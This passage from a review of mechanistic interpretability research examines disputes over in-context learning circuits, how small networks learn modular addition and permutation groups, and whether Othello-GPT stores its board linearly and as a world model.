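The test is also lenient. Everything before the end of the prompt runs normally, so the labels already hold the right information when the 189 heads read them. The late layers of neurons also stay in place. The result depends on the replacement values too. When those values were averages from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all.

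Gao and Gao conclude that the account is not sparse, meaning that no small set of heads produces the behavior. Ablating any single reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads barely changed it. They attribute this to the limited strength of each head's output. No head adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so switching the new sentence from one class to the other can change a head's contribution by at most 0.4 nats. The whole margin changes by 1.33 nats, which requires at least four heads.

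Half of that change came from 14 heads and 80% from 46, far more than the minimum. Output strength explains why one head is not enough, but not why the model uses dozens. When the team amplified three readers and ablated the other seventeen, the three could not make up for the loss, so the others must carry information that the three lack. Some steps are concentrated in fewer heads, with two doing much of the computation of the new sentence's class. The circuit covers short sentences, mostly with two possible labels, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the minimality test, which removes other heads first.

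Later work has confirmed the induction mechanism and found more inputs that its heads use, but it has narrowed the claim about how much in-context learning the mechanism explains. In small attention-only models, induction heads account for nearly all of the loss-based score that Olsson and colleagues used. In larger models, the heads that pass the standard induction test contribute much less to many few-shot tasks than function-vector heads do. Induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads for the loss-based score in most of these larger models, but this doesn't show that they account for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for that claim as medium and correlational, which was about right.

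## Did researchers agree on how small networks learn modular addition and group operations?

Several teams have exhaustively studied the same small networks trained on arithmetic and still disagreed about how they work. These networks should be easier to explain than language models, because a researcher can run every input, read every weight and check every answer. In a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible inputs.

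### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around, so on a twelve-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but got the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The team worked out the following algorithm from the trained weights:

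1. The network converts each number a into waves, cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113. These two values place a on a circle, and the frequency k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
2. The attention heads and neurons add the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The network scores each candidate answer c by how close it is to the sum:

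score(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Here αₖ is the weight of frequency k, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

The twelve-hour clock shows why several frequencies help. For 10 + 3 with frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 1 o'clock, has a score of 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score cos 30°, or 0.87. Adding frequency 5 with equal weight raises the right answer's score to 2 and cuts both neighbours' scores to 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 11 and 3, which score 1, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1.

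The evidence looked strong. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously hurt performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The algorithm also explained the delayed jump in accuracy on new pairs. The rotation mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and accuracy rose only afterwards, as the training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

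*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described what the neurons produce but not how. The identity in step 2 requires multiplying waves, but a neuron only sums its inputs and replaces negative sums with zero.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock and reported a second one, the pizza, in very similar networks. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every head gave all tokens the same weight. Fixed attention can't multiply the inputs, so the second network needed another way to add angles.

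The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by finding the line. This requires only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily. The resulting score has an extra factor:

pizza score(c) ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 have the same answer, but the factor is 0.97 for the first and 0.26 for the second. For 10 + 4, the two numbers are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre. This circle then gives no information, and the network has to use circles with other frequencies.

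Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to tell the algorithms apart. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its overall variation. It is usually below 0.4 for the pizza algorithm and above 0.4 for the clock algorithm. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the two inputs have the same effect on a score, as they should in the pizza algorithm.

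| Measure | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle and compared its scores with the pizza and clock formulas. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the clock formula explained 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found a similar overlap in artificial data, where the waves that describe a clock explained 81% of the variance in a perfect pizza, and vice versa. A high share of variance is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers also test the alternatives.

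When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed ordinary attention into fixed attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Some seemed to use both, and many used neither. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and the team left the others for later study.

### One algorithm or two?

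McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one strategy. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

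A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, but a neuron can still fire for sums that lie close together on the circle set by its frequency. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different sets, and combining these sets narrows the possibilities to one answer. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted that prediction closely.

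This establishes a shared strategy, but because the template covers both algorithms, it cannot show that the networks compute the same thing. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made that stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at each group's inputs together. In both the clock and the pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle. Neurons in the clock network also responded most when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a mark of the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

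Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues wrote that they define the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its output scores, not by the circuit that produces them. By that definition the two networks still differ, since 0.17 and 0.85 are measurements of the outputs. The newer result is about the inputs to the neurons, where the evidence that the two networks are alike is strong because it comes from the original models.

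The architecture also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* uses networks with separate weights for the two numbers and reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all of them, well inside the clock range. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network receiving the two numbers separately formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. Its neurons responded about equally whatever the distance between a and b.

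Later work has confirmed the circles and single-frequency neurons that Nanda and colleagues described, but it explains differently how the neurons combine the two numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that a network's random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron learns.

The rotation idea also turned out to cover modular multiplication, which had seemed to need another algorithm. Researchers had found nearly all frequencies at once in networks trained on this task and inferred a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the spread of frequencies to measuring with waves suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When measured with waves matched to the exponents,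 a network trained on multiplication modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, much like one trained on addition.

### Three accounts of permutations

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, in which every element has another that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the result can depend on which comes first.

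A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on other groups use those groups' matrices in the same way that networks trained on modular addition use rotations. To combine x and y, the network multiplies their matrices. It then scores each candidate answer z by multiplying the result by the matrix for z's inverse and adding up the diagonal entries. The correct answer gets the highest score. They also found that each neuron drew on a single irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller ones. One algorithm for all groups would be good evidence for universality, which Olah and colleagues had proposed for vision networks.

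Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up exactly for reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that the left and right inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. For example, all the reorderings that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

A neuron can test for that coset by comparing the place where the first step puts object 1 with the place from which the second step moves an object to place 5. The combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when these two places match. The network assigns each place a different number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), reverses the signs for one of the steps, and adds the two numbers. If the places match, the sum is zero and the neuron does not activate. If they differ, the sum is positive or negative,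 and one of two neurons with opposite signs activates. Testing all 25 combinations of object and place identifies the reordering without multiplying matrices.

Stander and colleagues supported this account with causal experiments, but concluded that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) supported observations by both teams, finding single-representation neurons and coset patterns in all the networks it examined. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who replied to Makelov.) But Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left many of the weights undetermined and had not mentioned the bias, a constant that the network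 adds to each score.

Their own account relies on small sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only rearrange. For reorderings of four objects, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five objects there are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors. Because the matrices only rearrange the vectors, the neuron's inputs take few values, which produces the coset pattern. A neuron with both properties must have inputs of this form.

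The new account also explained why networks in the earlier data learned one four-dimensional representation of the group of permutations of five objects much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' causal experiments on a network that the coset account could not describe, and found effects in the same direction. Passing these experiments therefore provided little support for the account, though failing them could have counted against it.

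The teams disagreed because each had found a true property that more than one algorithm could produce. They had every weight and a complete list of right answers, so the dispute did not come from a limited understanding of the model, as the rival circuits in GPT-2 small might. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the dispute as a reminder that experts disagree, and notes that researchers in these studies already knew how to solve the task. Knowing a solution gives researchers a pattern to look for, and they can then mistake a partial match for the whole mechanism.

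### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is to turn an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the real network, ideally in less time than it takes to try every input. In the group task, the program works in four steps:

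1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for the idealised network's lead, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs where the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must be right on all of these.

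A false explanation cannot inflate the guarantee, because the program measures the gap between the idealised network and the real one. The program's speed also matters, because running every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding. The vector-set account saves time because its idealised network behaves the same way for every pair of inputs, so one run is enough to check that network's accuracy.

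The team trained 100 networks on reorderings of five objects:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Vector-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The team reports no such program for the representation account, so it did not test all three explanations this way. The 50.4% average combines guarantees near 100% for roughly half the networks with 0% for most of the others. When the team inspected the networks, it found that 45 of the 100 departed from the vector-set account in identifiable ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The proof exposed gaps in the team's own explanation that the coset and single-representation patterns could not have revealed, because those patterns appear in every network.

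A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the explanation is wrong or that the program made overly pessimistic assumptions about details the explanation left out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this about their coset program, so the 0% shows that the coset account is incomplete but not that its observations are false. Researchers also have to translate an informal explanation into a program by hand, and no proof checks that translation.

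The same approach helped with the step that Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* treats the neurons as terms in a sum that approximates an integral, and uses this to bound the error without trying every input.

So far the method saves little time, about a second and a half per network in the group task. Gross and colleagues developed it on one-layer transformers that have no neurons and pick the largest number from a list. They found that the unexplained errors in each part of the network add up when the proof assumes the worst case for all of them, and suggested that later work might have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

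## Does Othello-GPT store the board linearly or non-linearly?

The teams that studied arithmetic networks knew in advance which patterns to look for. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, however, looked for a pattern the network does not use. When simple tools failed to find it, they concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated form.

### The original experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

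Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming a square, and the network was not given the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network without the games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the performance.

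The team's linear probes, which classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, did little better on the trained network than on one with random weights. The team also tried a two-layer probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, sets negative results to zero, and takes weighted sums of what remains. It can therefore read relationships that a single weighted sum cannot. Its error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer of the trained network but never below 25.4% on the random network. The random network was an important control because a powerful enough probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves.

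To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. They ran the network on part of a game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. After the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe read the changed board.
3. They ran the next layer, which partly restored the old board, and adjusted the activations again. They repeated this up to the last layer.
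4. If the changed board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted every illegal move it included and every legal move it missed.

Across 1,000 positions that can occur in a legal game, the edited network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Across 1,000 positions that cannot occur, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. These results are strong evidence that the network uses information about the board. The team also concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", based on the gap between the linear and non-linear probes. The successful edits do not settle whether the representation is linear, because editing through a non-linear probe could work in either case.

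### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda had reason to hope that the board was not stored non-linearly, because if networks store features as directions, researchers can read a feature with a weighted sum and trace which earlier parts of the network wrote it. His 2023 write-up of about 20 hours of experiments, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes the first clue, a set of neurons that fired on every other move.

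One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, fired on black's turns when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when these colours were reversed. It also seemed to fire only when C0 was empty. In Nanda's numbering, these three squares lie next to each other on a diagonal, so a player who moves to C0 traps the opponent's disc on D1 against their own disc on E2. The neuron therefore responds to a pattern that makes C0 a legal move for whichever player's turn it is.

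The rules are the same for both players, so the network can use the same neurons for both if it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda trained one linear probe only on black's turns and another only on white's. Both were nearly perfect, and the direction for "black" in one was almost exactly the direction for "white" in the other. A linear probe trained on all the moves has to use a single direction for "black", and no direction works for both players' turns.

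A little algebra shows why. Give each quantity a value of 1 or −1:

- Ownership, m, is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.
- Turn, t, is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is.
- Colour, c, is 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white.

Colour is then the product of the other two, c = m × t:

| Ownership (m) | Turn (t) | Colour (c) |
|---|---|---|
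| 1 (mine) | 1 (black to move) | 1 (black) |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black to move) | −1 (white) |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white to move) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white to move) | 1 (black) |

Suppose some weighted sum of ownership and turn, am + bt + d, were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black rows would require a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0, and adding these gives d > 0. The two white rows would require −a + b + d < 0 and a − b + d < 0, and adding these gives d < 0. Since d cannot be both positive and negative, no such sum gives the colour.

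A two-layer probe can compute c, because c = |m + t| − 1 and two units that each turn negative values into zero are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned to combine ownership and turn in a similar way. If so, the non-linear step was in the probe, and the network itself stored something simpler.

The algebra also explains why the linear probes scored as high as they did. Empty squares are easy to identify, because a filled square never becomes empty again. On average over a game, about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right on 47% of squares plus half of the other 53%, or about 73.5%. The linear probes on colour scored 75% to 80%, so they learned little about colour.

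### Accuracy layer by layer

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the network that Li and colleagues had released. Wattenberg had also worked on the original study. (The Nanda and colleagues who studied modular addition were a different team.) Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained a new network of the same size for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* and found almost the same pattern.

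The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe identified correctly. The two colour columns convert the original team's error rates into accuracies.

| After layer | Linear probe, colour | Two-layer probe, colour | Linear probe, ownership | Linear probe, ownership, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
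| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

After every layer, the linear probe with the new labels is more accurate than the two-layer probe with the old ones. Nanda and colleagues list their first ownership figure, 90.9%, under the stage before the first layer, but this is probably a labelling error. At that stage the stream contains only the latest move and its position in the sequence, and in another of their tests a probe there distinguished empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time. Shifting the figures one layer later, as in the table, brings them within 0.1 percentage points of the new network's at every layer.

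Their random-network baseline also looks wrong. They report that a linear probe on a network with random weights was right only 34% to 37% of the time, which is worse than always guessing "empty". Li and colleagues' equivalent baseline was right up to 73.3% of the time, almost exactly what a probe would score by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colours. The ownership probe still beats this higher, fairer baseline by about 26 points.

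### Simpler edits

If the network uses ownership directions, changing the board it represents should not require gradient descent. Nanda tested this by reversing the sign of the layer 4 output's coordinate along the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square. The predicted moves changed to match the edited board in most of the cases he tried, though he sometimes had to adjust the strength of the edit or make it a layer earlier. He called this experiment the weakest part of his investigation because he had looked only at individual games.

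Nanda and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,000 positions, adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent through the two-layer probe | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 errors | 0.12 errors | 0.10 errors |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 errors | 0.02 errors |

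The simple method works at least as well as gradient descent, and it is more convincing because gradient descent can push activations into states that the network never reaches by itself. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained only to read the board, so the directions' effect on the predicted moves is a separate test. The searches in GPT-2 small that found a dormant path, by contrast, selected a direction for its effect on the answer. Nanda and colleagues still chose the strength of the edit and the layers to apply it to, and they found that it worked only if they applied it at enough layers.

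Both later teams also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, or only to the opponent's, and these patterns do not depend on any probe. Another linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions more closely matched the board with that disc unflipped, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit.

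### How small can the network be?

Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with fewer layers and heads. The smallest, with one layer and one head, still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time, and the larger ones did so more than 99% of the time. A linear probe could read ownership about equally well after the first layer of networks with one, four or eight layers.

To see whether the networks used this information, the team trained a second map that turns a board into an activation. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on the second move, and replaced the activation at one layer with the map's output for the board after the first move. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should then resemble those it makes after the first move. In the eight-layer network, this worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had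 no effect in the last two layers, even though the probe was almost perfectly accurate there. A four-layer network with one head behaved much like the full-sized one, but the edits did not affect the one-layer networks.

Hazineh and colleagues concluded that shallow networks contain the board but do not use it to choose moves. For the one-layer networks, their test could hardly have shown anything else, because they edited the activation after the only layer. Only the conversion into scores remained, with no later heads or neurons to work out the legal moves on a different board. The same problem affects the last layer of the larger networks. The experiment does show that a probe's accuracy can be highest where an edit has no effect, so accuracy is a poor guide to where a network uses its information.

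### How much of a probe's score comes from the moves alone?

A random network is one baseline for a probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes another, the floor, which is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without any access to the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The gap between the two is the headroom, and a probe's score can be restated as the share of the headroom that it covers:

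share of headroom = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's baseline for Othello uses the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. For each square, it records whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. A probe's improvement over this baseline measures what it gains from the effect of flips. Garg tested Li and colleagues' released network on 1,000 new random games.

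| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe on colour does worse than a classifier that is given who placed each disc and ignores every flip. Garg also trained a linear probe on the placement record and the network's activations together. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for colour but raised it by 0.180 for ownership, so the difference between the two kinds of label does not depend on how Garg calculates the headroom.

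The comparison is slightly unfair to the colour probe because the classifier behind the 0.80 floor can be non-linear. Garg's placement record gives each disc's player relative to the player about to move, so colour is again the product of ownership and turn, which is hard for a linear classifier to recover. With only linear classifiers, the floor is 0.762, which is still above 0.745. A description of the moves that included rough estimates of the flips would raise both floors and lower all the shares.

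Garg's non-linear colour probe scored 0.892, well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reported for the same network. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and calls the result a lower bound. The small training set is a plausible cause of the gap, because a non-linear probe has to learn the product of ownership and turn separately for each square. The information was available in the activations, since the linear ownership probe, which has a simpler function to learn, reached 0.986 with the same positions. Garg's non-linear probe did just as well on ownership, at 0.985.

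If the original 98.3% accuracy held on Garg's test games, the non-linear colour probe would cover about 91% of the headroom, nearly the same as the linear ownership probe. The 45% therefore reflects how much data the probe had more than what the network stores. Garg's result for the linear colour probe is more secure, because three later teams measured its accuracy at about 75%, and even the original 79.6% would be no better than the placement floor.

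### What "linear" means

The original measurements have largely held up. Linear probes fail to read colour, non-linear probes succeed, and the network uses the board when it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their results do not contradict these findings, but they did replace the explanation. The network does not store colour linearly, but it does linearly store whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

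Many researchers took the episode as support for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in their activations. The episode appealed to them partly because it looked like a successful prediction. Nanda reports that, before anyone knew the answer, Chris Olah had predicted that the two-layer probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg expected a non-linear one. Nanda called the result "moderate evidence" for the hypothesis and warned that extending the result from Othello to language models was speculative. Othello has one correct description of the board, and the network needs it for almost every prediction. The network can also devote a lot of space to the board, which takes up 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions at two directions per square.

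The episode also shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a researcher who fails to find a linear representation can always say that the labels were wrong. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves with an example from physics. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a non-linear representation of distance but a linear representation of squared distance, which Newton's law uses. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

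In Othello, one set of labels is preferable for reasons independent of the probe's success. The rules treat the two players alike, some attention heads attend to only one player's moves, and adding an ownership direction changes the model's predictions as expected. Without such evidence, relabelling until a linear probe works would show very little about how the model stores the board.

Two studies from 2024 found features that are not single directions even when relabeled. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. These networks read one token at a time and keep a single running state. The smallest networks used a different order of magnitude, rather than a separate direction, to store the token at each position.

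Two-digit numbers give a rough analogy. The number 37 holds a 3 and a 7 in one quantity at two scales. Two cut-off points pick out the numbers that start with 3, but the numbers that end in 7 are scattered along the whole line. Reading the second digit requires removing the first, which a weighted sum cannot do. Larger recurrent networks did learn linear representations. The result from the smaller networks refutes the strong claim that networks represent information only as directions, but it comes from a simple task and a recurrent architecture, so it does not show that transformers store information this way.

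In the other study, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search language models for features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week arranged in one circle and the months in another. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggested that the models use these circles for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The arrangement resembles the circles of numbers in the modular addition networks.

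This departs less from the hypothesis than the recurrent networks do. The days still lie in a two-dimensional plane, and a weighted sum can read either coordinate, but no single direction represents the day of the week. A linear probe would not reveal the circle, because a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six. Probes for all seven days could succeed, and a researcher might conclude that the model stores seven separate features.

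## Does Othello-GPT's board representation amount to a world model?

Researchers who say that Othello-GPT has a "world model" may mean any of three things:

- **Readable:** a simple probe can recover the board from the network's activations.
- **Used:** the network relies on that board when it predicts moves.
- **Computed by the rules:** the network works out the board and the legal moves as a short program for Othello would.

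Linear probes can read the ownership of squares from the network's activations, and editing the board representation changes the predicted moves, which shows that the network uses it. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the probes and found that simple edits along their directions make the network predict the legal moves of the edited board almost perfectly.

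The network might still hold a second copy of the board that the probes miss. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for one in layer 5 (these studies number the eight layers from 0 to 7). Their probe was 99.4% accurate. After they erased the directions it used, a new probe trained on what remained was only 33% accurate. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, though the 33% figure is odd because always guessing "empty" would do better.

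Whether the network computes the board by the rules is much less clear.

### A bag of heuristics

In a 2024 post, four researchers gave their "best guess" that Othello-GPT has learned a bag of independent heuristics, each covering a small part of the board. They called their report interim and could not rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm.

Their clearest example is neuron 421 in layer 1. It fires when the latest move is A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", because the player who has just moved to A4 is now the opponent. The check on B4 works like this:

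1. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about whether anyone has played B4.
2. If someone has, the heads switch off neuron 377 in layer 0.
3. If nobody has, neuron 377 fires and suppresses neuron 421.

This is cruder than the real rule, which depends on who owns the discs in between. The neuron sometimes fires when it should not, and later layers correct the mistake. It also applies its rule only to these squares.

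The researchers also tracked the probe's reading of each square through the network. It often rose and fell between layers 0 and 4, as it would if many unreliable rules were adding up. This evidence is weaker because they had trained the probe on layer 6. They noted that separate probes for each layer might give different results.

There is more evidence about how the network gets from the board to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these patterns for a single move with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% with a looser F1 cut-off of 0.9.

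Ablating these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. Ablating the ones in layer 7 raised it by 15%, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The researchers suggested that this evens out the probabilities, since every legal move is equally likely in the random games the network trained on.

### Finding the rules automatically

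Two of the four researchers later worked with Singh and colleagues to automate the search. For each neuron, the team trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. Each prediction used up to four questions about who owned each square, which square the last move filled and which discs it flipped.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, so this share does not represent the whole network. Some of the other neurons may follow rules too long for these trees to capture, or function only in groups.

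The team replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their decision trees, and the network still predicted legal moves well. Performance dropped sharply when the team instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their averages, especially in layers 5 and 6.

For a more specific test, the team took each of the 60 playable squares and chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

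| Effect on the legal move | Targeted pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Targeted pattern, outer 48 squares | Other pattern, outer 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Cases that fell below 10% of the original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases that fell below 1% of the original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

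Singh and colleagues describe this as a five- to tenfold stronger effect, but that holds only for the stricter measures on the outer squares. The average fall in probability was only about twice as large. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. Some of these moves may also have been legal because of a third pattern, which the comparison did not exclude.

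The trees predicted neurons about as well when the team gave them the network's own readings of the board instead of the true board. This suggests that the rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6 take the internal board as input, which would be evidence that the network uses it. There is much less evidence that the network builds that board with heuristics, and it comes mainly from the detailed study of neuron 421. Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit this kind of rule.

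### Does the network behave as if it had one board?

Another approach ignores the network's internals and checks whether its predictions are consistent with a single underlying state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) first shows why counting legal moves is not enough. In its example, two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and any column with space is a legal move. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

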